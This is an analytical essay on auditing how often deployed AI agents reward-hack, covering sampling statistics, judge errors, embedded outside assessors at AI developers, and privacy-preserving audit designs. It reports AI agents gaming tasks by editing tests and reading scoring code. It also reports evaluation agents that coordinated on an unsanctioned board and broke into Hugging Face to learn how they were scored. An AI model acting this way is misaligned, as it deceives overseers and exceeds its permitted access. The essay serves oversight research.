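Reward hacking also clusters by task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a smaller set on AI research. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually hacked in every run. An auditor who saw only that task could not estimate o3's overall rate of hacking, even from several hundred runs.

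The usual remedy is to resample whole clusters. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find similar comments in reviews of 82 scientific papers. To calculate the uncertainty, the researchers drew 82 papers at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and each time also varied the judge's error rates and applied the correction. An auditor could resample customers in the same way. A customer responsible for half the hacks would appear twice in some draws and not at all in others, so the resulting range would be suitably wide.

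Clustering also affects what an auditor can conclude from finding no hacks, because the usual calculation assumes independent sessions. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no hacks in 300 independent sessions would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), so an auditor who finds none can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. By the rule of three, the upper limit after finding no cases in n sessions is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 sessions.

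But suppose the 300 sessions came from ten programmers with 30 each, and hacking depended entirely on how each programmer had set up the agent. The auditor would really have ten observations, and the upper limit would be about 26%. Most real samples fall between these extremes. In every case, the limit applies only to the kind of traffic the auditor sampled.

A count of zero also means little unless the check could have found something. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a food-ordering agent whose automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch. Human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. The judge model had often recorded such problems, but its rubric had no suitable category. In a larger set of conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty carts or order confirmations, and 113 of them were filed under "brand voice". The gate did not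 use the judge's scores in any case, and failed a conversation only for a crash or a broken hard-coded rule. No correction can recover a defect rate from a check like that. A misuse monitor with no category for edited tests would likewise report zero cases, however often agents edited them.

### What a deleted month costs later

A developer that measures reward hacking every month will eventually want to replace its judge with a better one. Suppose the new judge catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags only 3% of honest sessions. If the true rate of hacking stayed at 2%, the flag rate would fall from 6.6% to 4.7%, and a chart of flags would make the model look markedly better.

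The simple solution is to run the new judge on the old transcripts, but a developer that deletes transcripts after 30 days can't do this. It could instead run both judges on the same month's transcripts and use the difference to adjust the earlier figures. This works reasonably well if the old judge is still available, but it assumes that the two judges would have differed by the same amount on last year's transcripts, which came from other models. Fiedler's results are a reason to doubt that assumption.

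*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) shows how large such effects can be. An older judge overcounted one kind of misbehaviour by about a factor of two, and by different amounts for different versions of the model. In another comparison, an apparent gap of 0.083 between two versions shrank to 0.002 when the researchers measured them together. They could do this because they had the models and could generate new runs. A developer can also rerun an old model, but it can't recreate the customer traffic from last January.

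Old transcripts matter even more when researchers discover a new kind of hack. OpenAI could trace calculator hacking back to GPT-5.1 because it still had conversations from several earlier months. Using the longer record, Williams and colleagues also report that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than they changed when the next model arrived. Someone with transcripts from only the month before a release and the month after it could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model.

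A hospital still does not have to let a developer keep its sessions for years. Developers can use public collections such as SWE-chat as a fixed set for comparing old and new judges, although a judge's error rates may differ on a hospital's work.

### Whether laboratory tests are enough

A developer could reply that nobody needs customers' transcripts, because researchers can measure reward hacking in a laboratory, where they can read every run, keep it indefinitely and score it again. They may not need a judge either. Roth and colleagues' software recorded every time an agent opened one of the planted files, so each recorded hack was real, though the software would have missed any other kind. The experiment's 2,225 runs cost about $2,500 in total, and anyone can download them.

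Laboratory experiments are also better than field data for finding causes. Roth and colleagues could change one sentence of the instructions and keep everything else the same, which no study of customers' sessions can do. A good experiment is probably more useful than a million private transcripts for showing that a model will game a task at all, or that a particular fix works.

A benchmark can't show how often models hack in ordinary work, because the rate depends so heavily on the task. Roth and colleagues also ran four models on two older benchmarks. The models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, but at most 2% on EvilGenie. The ranking of the models changed too. GLM 5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three but hacked the fewest tasks on ImpossibleBench.

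Combining such results into an overall rate requires knowing how common each kind of task is. Suppose a model games 90% of tasks with contradictory tests and 1% of all others. If contradictory tests make up 1% of real work, the overall rate is 1.9%. If they make up 10%, it is 9.9%. Only data from real use can show which rate is closer, but the data needn't include full transcripts. The wholesaler could count how often its tests turn out to be wrong without sharing any code.

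Models also recognise tests, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.2. They often do so from clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. A model might behave better because it suspects someone is watching, or worse because it treats the score as the only goal. METR suggests something like the second for o3, which could read the entire scoring function in RE-Bench and may have been more inclined to look for ways around it.

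Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, largely avoids this problem. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest forecasting errors, including the 21-fold one for calculator hacking, to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Better engineering could therefore make the method considerably more accurate, but OpenAI can't replay conversations it didn't store, so customers with zero data retention (ZDR) would be missing from the simulation too.

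## How outsiders could check the figures

An outsider who wants to check a developer's published rate of misbehaviour can ask to examine the records inside the company, or can write a test for whoever holds the transcripts to run. Anthropic and OpenAI both began admitting outside assessors on new terms in the autumn of 2026. The second method is less developed. Most of the components it needs exist, but nobody appears to have used them to publish a rate of reward hacking across many customers.

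### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, named the first four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Much of their work concerns training. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards attempts that score well.

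| Assessor | What it studies | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| Goodfire | How a model changes during training, and how to fix problems | The model's internals |
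| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing monitors missed | Samples of checkpoints, of training and evaluation runs, and of monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, selected evaluations, and many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs |

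Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and plans to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment.

Transluce's assessment is the most relevant to reward hacking. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff can read the models' unedited reasoning and use some of Transluce's own tools. They could apply the kind of rubric they used on public coding sessions and report how often OpenAI's judges miss a hack. If the selected evaluations include the replayed Codex sessions, Transluce could also check rates that outsiders have so far been unable to verify. But OpenAI decides which evaluations to show and whether to grant requests for more. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and will report what it asked for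 and what OpenAI refused.

None of the four assessments appears to include customers' transcripts. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on training and internal use, and the wholesaler's session falls under neither. Full employee-like access wouldn't necessarily help, because OpenAI's employees generally can't read sessions covered by zero data retention (ZDR) or Private Retention.

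### What the assessors may publish

Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted version. Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish findings.

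Apollo and Transluce may both tell readers when a redaction affected their conclusions. That is valuable, but redacting a single number can still prevent readers from working out a rate. If a report listed 30 hacks and OpenAI redacted the number of sessions, a reader couldn't tell whether the rate was 3% or 0.003%.

Assessors may also have to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but it is harder to see why a developer would need one for a count of edited tests.

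### The complaint about access

Critics say the pilot falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

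OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and ask OpenAI to confirm things they have learned informally. These are reasonable points about a first attempt, and OpenAI has secrets worth protecting, but none of this explains why Altman promised more in September.

By early December, Apollo was also disputing how much of the announced access it would get. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and that discussions were continuing. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access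 During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had earlier said the pilot's terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

If Meinke is right, this restriction matters more than the missing Slack messages. One claim Apollo set out to test is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. An assessor with complete records could make some progress on that claim without any informal conversation with staff. Records from one part of one model's training can't settle it, even if staff talk freely.

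### What METR found in the Hugging Face logs

An incident in July 2026 shows how much outsiders can learn from transcripts when the developer has them. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

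Hugging Face's server logs might have revealed the break-in, but they would have shown little about the agents' motive. To establish that, an investigator needs the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another, and has to compare many transcripts, because a single run might show only one agent reading a message and acting on it. The motive also connects the attack to reward hacking, because these agents, like the one that changed 108 to 120, were concerned with how their work would be judged, though their actions were far more extreme.

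If the agents had been working for a bank under zero data retention, rather than on OpenAI's own evaluation, METR would have needed the bank's copy of the logs. Even with OpenAI's own evaluation, an outside investigator depends on the developer to hand over all the relevant logs, and the count of 1,200 agents can include only those that left a record.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident because it arose much earlier in development, which is a strong argument for admitting outsiders during development. There is also a case against leaving such investigations to employees. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI fired safety staff who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation, and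 that three former employees published a letter answering the allegations against them. Whoever is right about the firings, employees need the company's goodwill to keep their access to its logs.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI on access. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

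Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian report, describes the access Anthropic gives six METR researchers. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, including customers' data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

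The category for customers' data suggests that METR's team might come across such data. It doesn't mean that the team is allowed to search the wholesaler's sessions for edited tests, and Anthropic's contracts with its customers still apply.

Redactions can still remove a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information here, a broader right than the one it described in October. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

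METR also disagreed with its host in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that an early warning threshold had already been crossed. METR's ability to publish this disagreement suggests some independence, but readers still can't repeat its reasoning where the evidence is missing.

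Other evaluators may have weaker rights. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that both companies sought control over what auditors published, and that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators. Participating developers had already approved any disclosure of non-public information in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

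*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research institute GovAI, proposes a more demanding standard of continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter. The assessments would start with how developers monitor their internal agents, how they restrict those agents' permissions, and how well aligned the models are. A developer could let assessors examine all three without showing anyone a customer's transcript.

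### Sending the test to the logs

Customers refuse to share transcripts partly because they can't share one fact in them without sharing the rest. An auditor who needs to know whether an agent edited a test would also receive the pricing code in the transcript, and could copy it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) proposes arranging the flow of information so that the person asking a question gets the answer and as little else as possible.

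"Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency" divides the problem of sharing private information into five parts, which apply well to an audit that counts the tests agents edited. Input privacy means that the auditor doesn't read the code. Output privacy means that the published count doesn't expose a particular programmer or session. Input verification establishes that the transcripts are genuine, and output verification establishes that the agreed program produced the count. Flow governance covers who can change these rules. Most proposals solve only one or two of the five parts, so an auditor has to combine several proposals.

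Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only query a model and read its answers will miss problems that its internals or its developer's documents would reveal. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compare audits in finance, health and environmental regulation, and conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make anyone accountable unless institutions give outsiders an effective role. Even a well-designed program for counting edits would be unlikely to make a developer accountable if the developer could decline to run it.

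An outside check also needs a definite claim to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. For example, a count could disprove the claim "In October, the model made an unauthorised edit to a test in fewer than 0.5% of coding sessions", because it specifies a month, a unit and a behaviour. "Our model rarely games tasks" is too vague to test in this way.

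### A rubric that customers run themselves

An auditor could ask the wholesaler and 49 other companies to run the same judge model, with the same rubric, on their own logs. Each company would report how many sessions it examined and how many the judge flagged. Its programmers would also check a random sample of flagged and unflagged sessions and report how many were wrongly flagged and how many were wrongly missed. The auditor would send the rubric and the program and receive only these totals, so the transcripts would stay with each company. If the judge is an open-weight model running on the company's own server, the model's maker wouldn't see the transcripts either.

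The auditor needs the programmers' labels to correct the judge's errors, and they could be better than any outsider's.

But the auditor has to trust every company to follow the instructions. A company could leave out an embarrassing project, or run the judge five times and report the lowest figure. The programmer who checks the edited test might be the one who approved it. If only 20 of the 50 companies agree to take part, their total is weak evidence about the 30 that refused. Only the developer has the customer list needed to draw a fair sample.

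An audit of reward hacking across many companies is still a proposal, but the parts for one are available now. Transluce has published rubrics, and many companies have their own logs. PySyft, software built by the nonprofit OpenMined, lets a researcher write code without seeing the data. The data's owner then reviews the code, runs it and releases the result.

### A judge on sealed hardware

Sealed hardware could remove some of the need for trust. The company encrypts its transcripts and sends them to a judging program in a protected part of a machine, which releases only the totals, so the auditor can't read the code in the transcripts. The hardware also issues a certificate, called an attestation, that proves which program ran, so the company can't secretly substitute a more lenient judge.

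The auditor may also want to keep the rubric secret, so that developers can't train a model to avoid exactly what it describes. But the company wants to read the whole program before giving it access to confidential files. They could split the program in two and have the company inspect the part that controls what leaves the machine. That part would let out only a few numbers, whatever the rubric contained.

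Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever checks the program. More importantly, the certificate covers only the program, not the transcripts. If the wholesaler removed the session with the edited test before sending the rest, the hardware would still certify the wrong count. Nobody outside the company can open doubtful cases to check whether the judge's labels were correct. The company's programmers could label a random sample, but the auditor would then have to trust the company for part of the result.

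The hardware is already in use, but using it to certify a count of reward hacks appears to be only a proposal so far.

### A new category for existing monitors

OpenAI and Anthropic could add a category for task gaming to the monitors they run on customer-held logs. This would probably need the least new engineering of these methods, because it only requires transferring one more label or total.

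It shouldn't raise an alert for every case. At METR's setting of 5% false alarms, a company with 100,000 sessions without cheating a month would get 5,000 false alerts a month, and its security staff would soon stop reading them. A running total, with a small random sample for the company's programmers to check, would be more useful. The category would also need to be handled separately in enforcement, since customers shouldn't lose access because the model cheated on their task.

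Outsiders have to trust the developer, which trains the model, writes the judge and, under OpenAI's system, receives the categories. A developer could define task gaming so narrowly that little qualifies, or change the definition if the figures got worse. An outside auditor would need to control the rubric and get the totals directly. The monitors exist, but neither company has announced a category for task gaming.

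### Donated sessions

Donation gives outsiders the actual transcripts, so they can argue about individual cases and try new rubrics years later. It is also the only method here that researchers have used at scale, with SWE-chat and several smaller collections. The donor has to trust the researchers to remove passwords and personal details, and the researchers have to trust that the donor had the right to share the session. The wholesaler's programmer doesn't have that right, because the code belongs to the company and some of the orders in the transcript may name customers.

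Most donation schemes collect only what people choose to share, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of reward hacking. A better design would choose sessions at random, ask for each one, and record the refusals. If researchers asked for 1,000 sessions and received 100, they would know that 900 were missing. Asking before the work begins would also help, because programmers would decide before they knew whether the agent would do something embarrassing.

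A monitoring company or a toolmaker could instead ask for permission whenever its software found a probable hack. Even if only 1% of customers agreed, 5,000 cases would yield 50 transcripts. Researchers couldn't use them to estimate how common hacking is, but they could test judges on real work and find hacks that nobody had thought to look for. Software companies often disclose security flaws once they have fixed them, and they might come to treat agents' mistakes the same way. They have less reason to, because publishing a transcript exposes the company's own code and mostly helps strangers, whereas disclosing a flaw lets other users of the same software know to install the fix.

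### How much noise privacy adds

Totals can also leak information. If a company's running total of flagged sessions rises from 200 to 201 on a day when only one programmer worked, everyone in the office knows whose session was flagged. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced differential privacy, which limits such leaks by adding random noise to the published number.

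The privacy parameter, ε, limits how much adding or removing one protected unit (a person or session) can change the probability of any published result. The probability can change by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1. Smaller values of ε give more privacy but require more noise.

For a simple count, the noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and peaks sharply there. The distribution's scale is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one protected unit can change the count. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of a typical error, is √2 × Δ/ε.

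Suppose the judge flagged 200 of 10,000 sessions, and ε is 1. The noise then depends on what the count has to protect:

| What the count protects | Most it can change the count (Δ) | Typical noise | Range of 95% of published counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 1 | 1.4 | 197 to 203 |
| One user, with up to 100 sessions | 100 | 141 | −100 to 500 |
| One customer, with up to 5,000 sessions | 5,000 | 7,071 | −14,800 to 15,200 |

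Protecting individual sessions takes almost nothing away from the accuracy of the figures, but protecting users makes this particular count too inaccurate to use. The published rate could be anything from zero to 5%, and about 7% of the possible results would be negative. Yet users are normally the ones who need protection, since a programmer who ran 100 sessions gains little from a promise that covers only one of them.

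The auditor could count at most ten randomly chosen sessions per user. That would reduce the typical noise to 14. It would also hide part of the problem, because the user behind 41 of the severe evasion cases in Transluce's study could contribute no more than ten.

A larger pool works better because the noise doesn't grow with the number of sessions. If a developer's customers had 20,000 flagged sessions in a million, an error of 141 would be less than 1% of the count. But if 50 companies each added their own noise before reporting, the errors would combine to about 1,000 (141 × √50). A judge on sealed hardware could avoid this by totaling the true counts first and adding noise once.

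Publishing every month weakens the privacy guarantee. Under the simplest accounting, a user who appears in 12 monthly counts, each published at ε = 1, is protected only at ε = 12. At that level, the user's data could change the probability of a given set of published counts by a factor of up to about 163,000. To limit this, the auditor would have to publish less often or add more noise to each count.

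Organisations already use differential privacy on sensitive records. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, and *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to summaries of how people use chatbots. Companies could also apply it to counts of edited tests. But it only hides individual records in a total, so the count would still be wrong if a company left out its worst sessions.

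### Proving that no session is missing

An auditor could roughly check the transcripts a company supplied by adding up their tokens and comparing the total with the provider's bill. Even under zero data retention, a provider has to count tokens to know what to charge.

Suppose the invoice covers 500 million tokens and the transcripts contain 485 million, so 3% of the tokens are missing. If 2% of the supplied sessions contain a hack, and the missing sessions are about as long as the rest, the true rate is between 1.9% and 4.9%. But the company might have left out short sessions. If the missing sessions were a tenth as long as the others, they would make up nearly a quarter of all sessions, and the upper limit would rise to about 25%. A bill that listed the number of sessions would therefore be a much better check than one that listed only tokens.

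Outsiders can't tell from billing records whether someone rewrote a transcript without changing its length. The records also come from the developer, which may want a low figure for reward hacking as much as the customer does. If a company runs an open-weight model on its own server, there are no billing records to check.

Hashes can help an auditor detect whether a transcript has been changed. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. At the end of each session, the company's software would add a random value to the transcript, compute the hash and send it to the auditor. The hash would not reveal the contents, and the random value would stop anyone from guessing a short transcript and confirming the guess by hashing it. Months later, the auditor could ask for a session's transcript, or have a sealed judge read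 it, and check that it still matched the hash.

This is useful because the company commits itself before it knows which sessions an auditor will ask about, or what will count as a hack under next year's rubric. Haber and Stornetta described the idea in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* in 1991, and browsers now rely on a related system, Certificate Transparency, to expose improperly issued website certificates. Applying the idea to agents' transcripts for this kind of audit is a proposal, although some sealed hosts issue signed receipts that do nearly the same thing.

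A company could still avoid creating a hash for an embarrassing session, or hash a false transcript from the start. The provider's server could make both harder by signing a receipt for each request, with a hash of the text and a serial number. A gap in the serial numbers would reveal a missing request. The provider would need to keep the last serial number and perhaps the hashes, but none of the text. A ZDR contract would have to allow that. The auditor would have to trust the provider not to issue two sets of receipts.

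Once the hashes exist, spot checks can find deletions. If a company had deleted 30 of 10,000 transcripts, an auditor who asked for 300 at random would have about a 60% chance of noticing, and one who asked for 1,000 would have a 96% chance. Some transcripts will be missing for innocent reasons, such as a broken laptop or a customer using a legal right to have personal data erased. The auditor doesn't need to identify these, because they can count every missing transcript as a hack when calculating the upper limit. That would raise the limit by only 0.3 percentage points here, and a company couldn't lower it by deleting its worst sessions.
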